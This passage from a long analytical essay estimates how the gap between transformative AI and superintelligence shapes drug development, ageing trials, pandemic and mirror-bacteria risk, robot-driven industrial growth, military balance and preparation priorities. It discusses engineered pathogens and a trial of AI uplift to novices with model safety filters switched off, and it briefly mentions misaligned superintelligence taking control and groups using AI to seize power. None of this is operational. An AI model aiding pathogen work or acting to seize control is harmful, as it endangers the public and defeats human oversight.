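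Teslo also points out that AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs. She proposes running many more small, early trials, with less paperwork. In Australia, most of these can start once an ethics committee approves them, and industry leaders told her that this is about twice as fast as in the United States. Regulators could also accept *surrogate endpoints*, which are early measurements that predict the outcome patients care about. For example, bone density can be used in place of fractures, but the official process for accepting it took 12 years. Governments could begin these reforms before AI can do most research, and the reforms would help however long the interval between transformative AI and superintelligence lasts.

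For a disease where a treatment's effects are quick and obvious, a drug might take three months to design, two years to test in a combined trial, six months to approve and a year to reach most patients. These guesses add up to less than four years. If the first drug failed at the end of its trial, designing and testing a second would bring the total to six. Success rates therefore affect speed, unless companies test several drugs side by side.

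### Slower ageing as a test case

Ageing is the hardest part of Amodei's case to defend. He argues that doubling the lifespan would only repeat what happened in the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. He notes that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But the twentieth-century gain came largely from saving children from disease, as he accepts, so it is weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing itself.

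Proving that a drug slows ageing would take a long time even if it worked very well. Suppose 2% of 70-year-olds die each year and the death rate doubles with every eight years of age. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would barely change the death rate at first, because the treated group would start as old as the untreated group. A trial would need more than four million people to show fewer deaths within one year, about 29,000 to show it within five years, and about 3,000 within ten.

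A treatment that *reversed* ageing would be far easier to test. If it immediately gave 70-year-olds the death rate of people eight years younger, a one-year trial with about 6,000 people could detect the effect. Amodei favours another way to save time, which is to use a reliable biological measure of ageing that responds within months. Researchers would first have to show that changing the measure also changes how long people live. AI could look for candidates in old medical records, but a measure that predicts death in untreated people may not predict it in people taking a new drug.

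If five years passed between transformative AI and superintelligence, people might well start taking drugs that slow ageing, but nobody would know how much longer they would live. Pension funds and health services should plan for that uncertainty.

### Why threats may move faster

Better biological design also helps anyone who wants to cause a pandemic. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time.

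In early 2020, Covid cases in many cities doubled about every three days. At that rate, 100 infections become a million in 40 days. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so AI could hardly have shortened the design stage. But the first Western approvals came almost 11 months later, and at the end of 2021 about 40% of the world's people had still not had a dose.

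*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone could engineer a pathogen to spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infects, so that one release could kill most people on Earth unless the world had prepared. Nobody has shown that such a pathogen is possible. Attackers would have to run slow experiments, and they couldn't run human trials to check that a design works. Defenders have far more money, laboratories and skilled people, but they have to protect almost everyone from every attack.

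*Mirror-image bacteria* are a more distant danger. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of its members had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

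Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, though laboratories can ignore the recommendation. Scientists still disagree about how close to making a living cell the research should get, since individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs. Critics consider the danger remote and fear that broad limits would block useful work. The most direct way to find out who is right would be to make the bacteria, which the warning is meant to prevent. Between transformative AI and superintelligence, work that would take a decade at today's pace could take a few years, so it helps that this discussion began before any company had a product to defend.

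### Can AI make a beginner dangerous?

Language models score well on written tests of virology, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI can make up for a lack of that skill. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

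Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also tended to get further in the tasks they didn't finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

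The result makes a very large effect from those models unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

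The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which often made errors when analysing DNA sequences. Newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. Many participants also used the AI poorly, and 40% never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test trained biologists, who can tell when an AI is wrong and already have the practical skills. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether beginners' clumsiness is providing less protection.

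### Defences that take years to build

Some defences, such as clean air and masks, work against almost any pathogen, so governments can prepare them before knowing what the threat is. They can also slow an outbreak while a vaccine is developed. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If 100 infections doubled every three days, the disease could reach nearly everyone on Earth within those 100 days. If clean air and masks slowed the doubling to every 12 days, there would be about 32,000 infections on day 100.

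*Air cleaning* includes ventilation, filters and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs but barely penetrates human skin. The lamps already exist, but somebody has to install them and check their long-term safety. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. Equipping 1,000 a day would take about 16 years, and even 10,000 a day would take about 20 months.

*Protective equipment* is quicker. Reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters last for years and cost roughly $30 each, so a country could equip 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion. But it has to buy the masks before an outbreak, while factories can still meet demand.

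*Early detection* means regularly reading the genetic material in sewage and in samples from travellers, to find pathogens nobody was looking for. If cases double every three days, an outbreak noticed 30 days sooner will have caused about a thousandth as many infections. Setting up the laboratories might take only a year or two, but the staff would need time afterwards to learn what normal samples look like.

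*Manufacturing capacity* takes longest to expand in an emergency. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021. Giving everyone two doses within six months would require about three times that rate. Factories take years to build, and they need trained staff and something useful to make between pandemics.

### What fits into each length

If less than a year separated transformative AI from superintelligence, AI would produce many drug designs but hardly any new medicines. Patients would benefit mainly from drugs already in late trials, and perhaps from an emergency vaccine. The danger of a biological attack could grow much faster than these benefits, because a capable group might need only a design and an existing laboratory. Masks, detection systems and factories would help only if they were ready beforehand.

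Five years would be long enough to develop some very good treatments, mostly for diseases where the benefit shows within months and regulators have agreed to faster trials, but too short to prove that a drug slows ageing. A gap of this length may be the most dangerous for biological attacks, because AI could spread advanced skills widely while countries were still installing their defences. A country that started preparing at the beginning of the gap could finish its mask stockpile and detection network, and perhaps its vaccine factories, but would probably have installed air cleaning in only some of its buildings.

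Over twenty years or more, much of Amodei's list becomes plausible, and trials of anti-ageing drugs could run long enough to measure whether the drugs reduce mortality. Somebody could probably also make mirror bacteria by then, so the moratorium would have to last through several changes of government in every country with the necessary laboratories.

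## Robots, self-expanding industry and weapons

Many of the delays in medicine and brain research come from construction, because a limited number of people have to build the vaccine factories, microscopes and power stations. If AI could control robots well enough to do that work, including making more robots, the size of the human workforce would no longer limit production. This could cause an industrial explosion, and the same factories could make weapons.

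### From better-run factories to factories that copy themselves

A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone will leave many of them idle. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is why people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the workers, it would be profitable to invest far more of their output in new factories, and each round of building would make the next one larger. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

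In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the change to begin with AI directing human workers. An AI might watch through workers' phone cameras and advise them in real time, while other AI systems reorganised whole factories. As robots improved, they would replace the workers, until a network of factories could make everything it needed, including more factories. Factories would make parts for one another's machines, so only the network as a whole could reproduce, not any single robot. Molecular manufacturing might eventually replace ordinary machines.

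Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone. They attribute a factor of two to bringing average workers closer to the best, three to running companies better, and two to moving office workers into manual jobs. A forum summary of their argument, *The industrial explosion*, forecasts this "within a few years".

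That looks too optimistic. The best companies owe part of their lead to better machines and locations, which advice can't supply. Binder assumes that the best factories get only about 50% more from the same inputs than average ones, and that AI could close about a third of that gap, a gain of about 17% (*The AI industrial explosion, part 3*). Using that gain instead of the factor of three cuts the total to less than fivefold. Even then, the workers would need several times as much material and electricity.

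### What a doubling time means

The usual measure of an industrial explosion is how long output takes to double. Small differences in doubling time have enormous effects over a few years:

| Output doubles every | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 1 million times | 10²⁴ times |

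Some of these figures are impossible on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar think the world could raise its energy use by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which would let output double only 10 to 13 times if it grows in proportion to energy use.

Most published estimates of the doubling time are about a year. Davidson and Hadshar start from American manufacturers, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, the stock would grow by 48% a year. It would double in about two years, or in 17 months if the new equipment went to work at once. Davidson and Hadshar shorten the estimate to a year or less, because robots can work all night and AI might manage factories better.

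They also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back a price of $100,000 in five months. But today's price depends on robot makers using existing factories. Building new ones quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one. In their appendix, they nevertheless conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so the one-year estimate is very rough.

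Binder uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. Steel mills need electricity, and power stations need steel, so he calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together. The answer is again about a year, or 20 months if people consume half the output. The detailed version, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, gives 9 to 14 months with everything reinvested, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. In part 3, Binder gets four to eight months by removing offices and other things only human workers need, and by choosing cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Some methods from 1947 become attractive again because they used more labour and less machinery.

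These calculations agree partly because they all assume that machines can already do everything workers do. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder fairly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

Construction delays make the shortest doubling times especially doubtful. Under the simple formula in part 3, a six-month delay between making a machine and putting it to work lengthens a one-year doubling time to 16 months and a three-month doubling time to six months. With a six-month doubling time, output rises about 1,000-fold in five years, instead of the millionfold rise expected without the delay.

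*Better technology* would instead speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to become twice as fast after every one to five doublings of output, because costs fall as companies gain experience, though they found no trustworthy data for robots. If output doubled once a year at first, and growth became twice as fast after every three doublings, output would be 256 times larger after five years. Without the speed-up, it would be 32 times larger.

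Over only a few years, the slow start matters more than either of these adjustments. Today's economy makes many meals and haircuts but few of the machines that make other machines. Binder calculates that even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. After five years, the world would have less than three times as much electricity as today. This also makes a tenfold rise in output within a few years seem unlikely.

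### What robots could do in 2026

General-purpose robots are still far from running a factory. The trials below used humanoid or similar robots, and almost all the figures come from the companies involved.

| Robot and task | Reported result | Speed compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Aitu, handling fabric | 97% success at separating one type of fabric | 20–30% of a worker's output |
| Leju, loading car parts | Over 98% success on 60,000 parts | 35–40 seconds per part, against about 15 |
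| PIABOT G2, electronics factory | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | Not given |
| PIABOT G2, cutting threads in seat-belt parts | Not given | As little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Not given |

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports the Aitu and PIABOT trials and quotes Aitu's general manager as saying humanoids still can't run an entire production flow without people. Aitu's chief executive gave the 20–30% figure in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), which also describes robots at a car plant going back to the laboratory for adjustment. The Leju robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At their speed, a 98% success rate still means about two failures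 an hour.

The robot at BMW did the same job for eleven months in a space people had prepared for it. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when they meet a different part or an unexpected situation, which human workers handle routinely. AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor* quotes a BMW manager as saying that the robots on trial there are "still slower than humans".

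Laboratory tests show the same weakness. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a robot-control model that succeeded in 97.9% of attempts on one set of tasks and 50% on another. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a new camera angle or starting position usually disrupts such models more than new lighting does. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on real robots. One of them, an older model called ACT, succeeded 18% of the time under familiar conditions and 8% under changed ones. A factory that keeps every part in its place avoids such changes, so high success rates there don't show that a robot could do other jobs.

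Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* cites a research company's count of 19,100 worldwide, and Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives more than 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone, as reported by 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The lower counts fit better with figures from AgiBot, the largest maker, which says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* that it shipped 9,700 robots and had 43.1% of the market. That implies a total of about 22,500. Whichever count is right, few of the robots do economically useful work.

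A small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree costs about $13,500, but a complete industrial system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study cited by Centrum.cz. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by doing the work of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. A $100,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed would take 18 months to pay for itself, even if it never broke down.

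Binder thinks the main obstacle is controlling robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. He expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too. This is plausible, but AI could do most researchers' work before it could do every remote job, and recordings of physical work are scarce and expensive. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach Nearly $30 Billion by 2036* reports that batteries and overheating still limit how long humanoids can work. The interval could therefore begin well before robots are ready.

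### Building robots by the million

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines which parts would run out first if robots suddenly became good enough to be widely useful. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought every suitable reducer the world now produces, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 total. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* also argues that manufacturers could build hundreds of thousands of humanoids, but that nobody yet has enough useful work for them.

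Going further would require new factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Urgency can speed up production. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, as the country converted its economy to war production. But building the synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with government money.

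If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Each robot could work about four times as many hours as a person, so 10 million would replace at most 40 million workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce. These estimates leave out the effect of robots helping build other robots, which would matter more once millions were at work.

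### Chips, copper, power and permission

*Chips* are the most disputed limit. One reader of part 1 argued that chip production could hold back the whole economy, because the industry is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. But his figures assume that one AI server can replace over a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be 100 times too high or too low. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy still doubles in a little over two years. He accepts that a thousandfold error in computing needs would seriously slow growth. Recent experience also supports the reader, since memory chips became scarce and expensive from late 2025 even though AI companies had plenty of money to spend on them.

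*Minerals* look like a less serious constraint. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much again as in all of history. Ore mined today is about 0.5% copper. Part 1 estimates that this would fall to 0.37% after one doubling and to about 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. Below about 0.1%, extracting the metal could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only a little. Politics could limit mineral supplies sooner than geology, because China refines most of the rare earths used in robot motors and restricted exports of several in 2025.

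*Energy* is a stronger limit. Making a stock of buildings and machines four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder expects each doubling to take closer to two years than one if industry runs on solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs.

Binder also assumes that companies can get *permission to build*. American power projects finished in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid almost five years earlier, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres that companies had the money to build. Governments also restrict robots for security reasons. In July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, although The Robot Report notes that cheap Chinese models show how far mass production can lower costs. Binder replies that if one state refuses,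 another will accept and become much richer. That makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely, but any one country could still face delays of several years, which could use up a five-year interval.

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This works if people can retrain and move, but not if the task needs rare skills.

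Part 1 argues that growth needs investment rather than consumer demand, so it could continue even if people could not buy all the goods produced. If two equal countries could double their output in about ten months, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Fear of falling behind could therefore lead countries to keep investing even if consumers did not want the extra output. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, found "no decisive evidence of takeoff" as of June 2026.

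### Drones, arsenals and deterrence

Fast industrial growth would also change the balance of military power. *Cheap drones* would probably come first, because they need no new kind of factory. Ukraine's production of small attack drones began in workshops and grew to over two million a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030, up from 16 million in 2025. With AI control, each drone would no longer need its own pilot, so a small country could field a force that once required a large army.

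*Larger arsenals* of missiles, ships and aircraft would take longer, but automated factories could build them without taking workers from the rest of the economy. A lead matters more when industry grows faster. At 3% annual growth, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces 6% more. If output doubles every year, the leader produces four times as much as its rival, and if output doubles every three months, 256 times as much.

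*Missile defence* could be the most destabilising use of the new factories. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can still retaliate after an attack. Suppose it has 1,000 missiles, a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, and defences stop 90% of the rest. Ten still get through, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If both figures rose to 99%, the expected number getting through would be 0.1. No existing defence comes close to this against a large attack. But a country with vastly more factories could build many more interceptors, along with sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers. The weaker country could respond with decoys and more missiles, which may be cheaper than interceptors, but this would get harder as the production gap grew. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because they feared this kind of arms race.

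### Why a lasting lead could provoke an attack

A lead can be dangerous even if the leading country has no plans to use it. A weaker country might, for example, have a 40% chance of winning a war today but expect that chance to fall to 5% within three years. Even if it preferred peace, it would rather fight now than later. The leading country could promise never to exploit its advantage, but once it had overwhelming force, nobody could make it keep the promise. The weaker country might therefore attack early, perhaps by sabotaging chip plants, power stations or data centres, and the conflict could spread.

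A weaker country has less reason to strike if its rival's lead is temporary, because it can wait to catch up. The leader, however, may want to use its advantage before it disappears. Nuclear weapons reduce both temptations as long as each side can still retaliate. Growth in missile defence would matter so much because it could weaken that ability.

It isn't clear which country would lead. American companies have the best AI models, but China makes the great majority of the world's humanoid robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one, perhaps because they can override local opposition. If each side expected the other to pull ahead, both could feel pressure to act first, whether or not they were right. The danger could therefore begin years before an industrial explosion.

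### Industry in space

Industry in space would not be bound by Earth's limits on energy, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches this planet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a race for these resources among the challenges of rapid progress.

Factories that copied themselves could make a small head start very valuable. If a country landed 100 tonnes of such equipment on the Moon and it doubled every year, it would have about 100 million tonnes after 20 years. A rival that landed the same amount five years later would have only about 3 million tonnes by then. The first country could also occupy the best sites, such as the few places near the lunar poles that have almost constant sunlight, and guard them with machines built there.

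But nobody has built a factory network that can copy itself even on Earth, where its operators could buy missing parts. If just 1% of the lunar equipment had to come from Earth, building 100 million tonnes of it would require a million tonnes of supplies, and rockets now lift only a few thousand tonnes a year into orbit. There are also many asteroids, so a latecomer could use others unless the first arrival had grown strong enough to stop it. A first-mover advantage is plausible only once factories in space can make almost all their own parts.

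### How far industry could get before superintelligence

If less than a year separates transformative AI from superintelligence, there is no time for an industrial explosion. New factories would barely be finished, and existing ones could raise output only through better management and longer hours. Drones are the exception, because existing workshops could make many more of them within months. The risk of a first strike could also grow, even if industry had hardly changed, because governments might act on what they expected to happen next.

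If the interval lasted five years, robots could become common in factories, but the economy as a whole would probably not double. If robots were ready two years in, electricity generation would still be a year short of its first doubling when superintelligence arrived. Military production could rise much faster, because a government could give weapons factories priority for robots and electricity. This medium case is therefore the most dangerous for the military balance, because a country could build a large lead while leaving little time to negotiate about it.

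Twenty years would be long enough for a full industrial explosion. If robots were ready in year two, electricity supply would double by year six and again by year eight. If it then doubled every two years, the pace Binder expects without fossil fuels, it would be about 250 times today's level by year twenty. Problems with permits or chips could easily delay this growth by five years, but supply would still grow more than fortyfold by year twenty. Industry in space could also begin, though probably only near the end of the twenty years.

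## Deciding what to prepare now and what to leave for later AI

No government has enough people to work on pathogens, drones, missile defence, molecular factories and copied brains all at once. Leaving problems for later AI (deferral) would reduce the number that need work now, and some people who expect superintelligence think deferral would leave only one.

### The case for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an all-or-nothing view of preparation as common and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky as one source for it. On this view, the only useful preparation is work on alignment. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals that conflict with ours, would take control, and treaties on drones and asteroids would make no difference. An aligned one would work for human ends, and it could write better treaties than we can, design better vaccines and notice dangers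 that nobody had thought of.

Waiting also seems to lose little. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That many could match five years of work by a hundred experts in less than 15 minutes, provided that the work was all thinking. Today's experts also have to guess which technologies will succeed, while later AI will have better evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some kinds of work. People who search for new drugs by hand today will help only the patients who need those drugs before AI takes over the search.

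But the argument leaves out lasting harm that could happen before superintelligence. It also assumes that other preparations can't affect alignment. Countries that fear one another have a reason to take shortcuts on safety to build superintelligence first, so an arms agreement might make misaligned superintelligence less likely.

### When waiting fails

*The problem can come before the AI that could solve it.* A company's leaders, or a faction in a government, might use moderately capable AI to seize power. They would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because the AI could build on the power these people already hold. Sometimes the answer is to delay the problem. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond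 the Solar System until they had used superintelligence to work out fair rules.

*Early precedents can persist.* Governments are now deciding what they will accept in autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years, but hardly anybody could exploit space for decades of that time, so it is weak evidence that a new one would survive a rush for resources. A clear rule could still help by giving other countries better grounds to stop an illegal grab while they were strong enough to do it.

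*Institutions need years.* An AI could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. People also need time to learn enough to judge an AI's advice. If less than a year separates transformative AI from superintelligence, most of the officials and company heads in charge at the start will still be in charge at the end, so voters and boards will have chosen most of the decision-makers before the period begins.

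*Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first.* The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has much less reason to make that promise.

### A sure share or a chance of everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the last condition with a country that would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Both options give the same share on average, but the guarantee is better if a modest share is enough to keep the country safe and prosperous and a larger one would add little.

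Suppose that a share is worth its square root. A guaranteed 20% is then worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of winning everything is worth 0.20. The rival gains too, because a guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89 and an 80% chance of winning everything is worth 0.80, so both should sign before the race. Afterwards, the winner can keep everything, worth 1, by refusing to share.

The result depends on how quickly extra power loses its value. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake may prefer to gamble. The two sides' beliefs about their chances must also be compatible. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will accept a share of 49% or more, so a deal is just possible. At 80%, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. A lead worsens the terms for the weaker side before it makes a deal impossible. A favourite with a 99% chance of winning would demand about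 98%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the winner will keep its promise. A country with superintelligence might be able to ignore any court or army. One possible safeguard is to write the promise into the AI's instructions and let the other side check that the AI follows them. Nobody can yet check this reliably, so the countries would have to develop a method before the race ended.

### Questions for sorting

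These conditions suggest four questions to ask about any technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also supports a fifth, which is whether the people who need AI's help will be able and willing to use it. Security rules may keep the best models out of government offices, and politicians may not want AI's advice, since they already choose many advisers for their loyalty.

1. Could the technology do serious harm before AI can deal with it?
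2. Will decisions made in the next few years be hard to undo?
3. Does any part of the preparation take years, however good the AI?
4. Will an agreement become harder to reach once somebody is ahead?
5. Would the people in charge be unable or unwilling to use AI's help when it came?

If every answer is no, the planner can wait. If any answer is yes, early work is justified, but only on the part of the problem that can't wait. For example, if a treaty will take ten years and the research behind it will take an AI a week, diplomats should start now, but the researchers can wait.

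Answering the third question also gives the latest starting date, which is the date of the threat minus the time the preparation takes. Suppose the interval starts in three years and a dangerous pathogen could appear a year after that. A two-year programme could then start as late as two years from now. Cleaning the air in America's commercial buildings would take about 16 years at 1,000 buildings a day, so at that rate it would have had to start 12 years ago to finish in time.

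In the table below, "now" means preparation should start before the interval, "during" means it can start within the interval, and "leave" means it can wait for superintelligence. The last column adds the illustrative weights for the interval lengths marked "now": 31.5% for under a year, 45% for one to ten years and 23.5% for longer.

| Technology | Under one year | About five years | Twenty years or more | Weight on "now" |
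|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Now | Now | Now | 100% |
| Drones | Now | Now | Now | 100% |
| Larger arsenals and missile defence | Now | Now | Now | 100% |
| Industry in space | Now | Now | Now | 100% |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Leave | Now | Now | 68.5% |
| New medicines | Leave | Now | During | 45% |
| Robots and self-expanding industry | Leave | Now | During | 45% |
| Brain emulation | Leave | Leave | During | 0% |
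| Genetic enhancement | Leave | Leave | During | 0% |
| Molecular manufacturing | Leave | Leave | During | 0% |

A longer interval between transformative AI and superintelligence gives more technologies time to arrive, but also leaves more time to prepare for each one. Medicines and robots therefore need early work mainly in the five-year case, where reforms to drug trials or connections to the power grid could take most of the five years.

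Space is near the top even though factories there would come late, because countries may settle the rules soon. The percentages don't indicate how much to spend, since drafting space law might occupy a few dozen lawyers while defences against pathogens could cost billions. Items with equal percentages are ranked by how soon the harm could come, which is a matter of judgement.

It is still worth having a few specialists follow research on the technologies in the bottom three rows. Brain emulation's place in the table is the least certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early decisions about the rights of digital minds could last, and laws written for AI systems might later apply to emulated people. If so, some of the legal work on emulation belongs under "now".

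### Changing the order of arrival

Besides choosing when to prepare, governments and funders can try to change which technologies come first. In 2002, Nick Bostrom named this *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that a ban could completely stop the development of anything profitable, but thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

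The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that nothing required people to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

AI could make a weapon arrive before the defence against it, even if the defence would otherwise have come first. Suppose that at today's pace the weapon needs ten years of work and the defence needs eight, so the defence arrives two years earlier. AI then makes work on the weapon ten times faster, but work on the defence only twice as fast, because people have to build and install it. The weapon now arrives after one year and the defence after four. Each extra year of defensive work finished before AI speeds things up would shorten that three-year gap by six months.

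*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends advancing three kinds of protective technology. *Safety technologies* change the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as vaccines do. *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power is the best-documented substitute. Sandberg reports that the price of panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about a ninth.

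Slowing a technology down is harder, but sometimes possible. In Sandberg's survey, past bans tended to work when the technology needed large and visible equipment, few people wanted it, and one authority could decide. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. American limits on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. On this evidence, a moratorium on mirror bacteria has a reasonable chance while few people want them, but a ban on software for breaking into computers has very little. A ban that some people evade can still be worth having. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares it to the lock on his front door, which is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

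### Defence without a central protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries about who would control the protective technologies. *d/acc* (2025), the follow-up to his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), develops what he calls decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants defences that work even if the people or AI systems in charge are incompetent or hostile.

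His example is a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and cheap pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day or so of its identification. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home when infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. This is the outcome he is aiming for, but the filters would have to be installed years earlier.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people in AI safety. They agreed that defensive technology would be a good plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but thought it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, the world would also have to slow the dangerous work.

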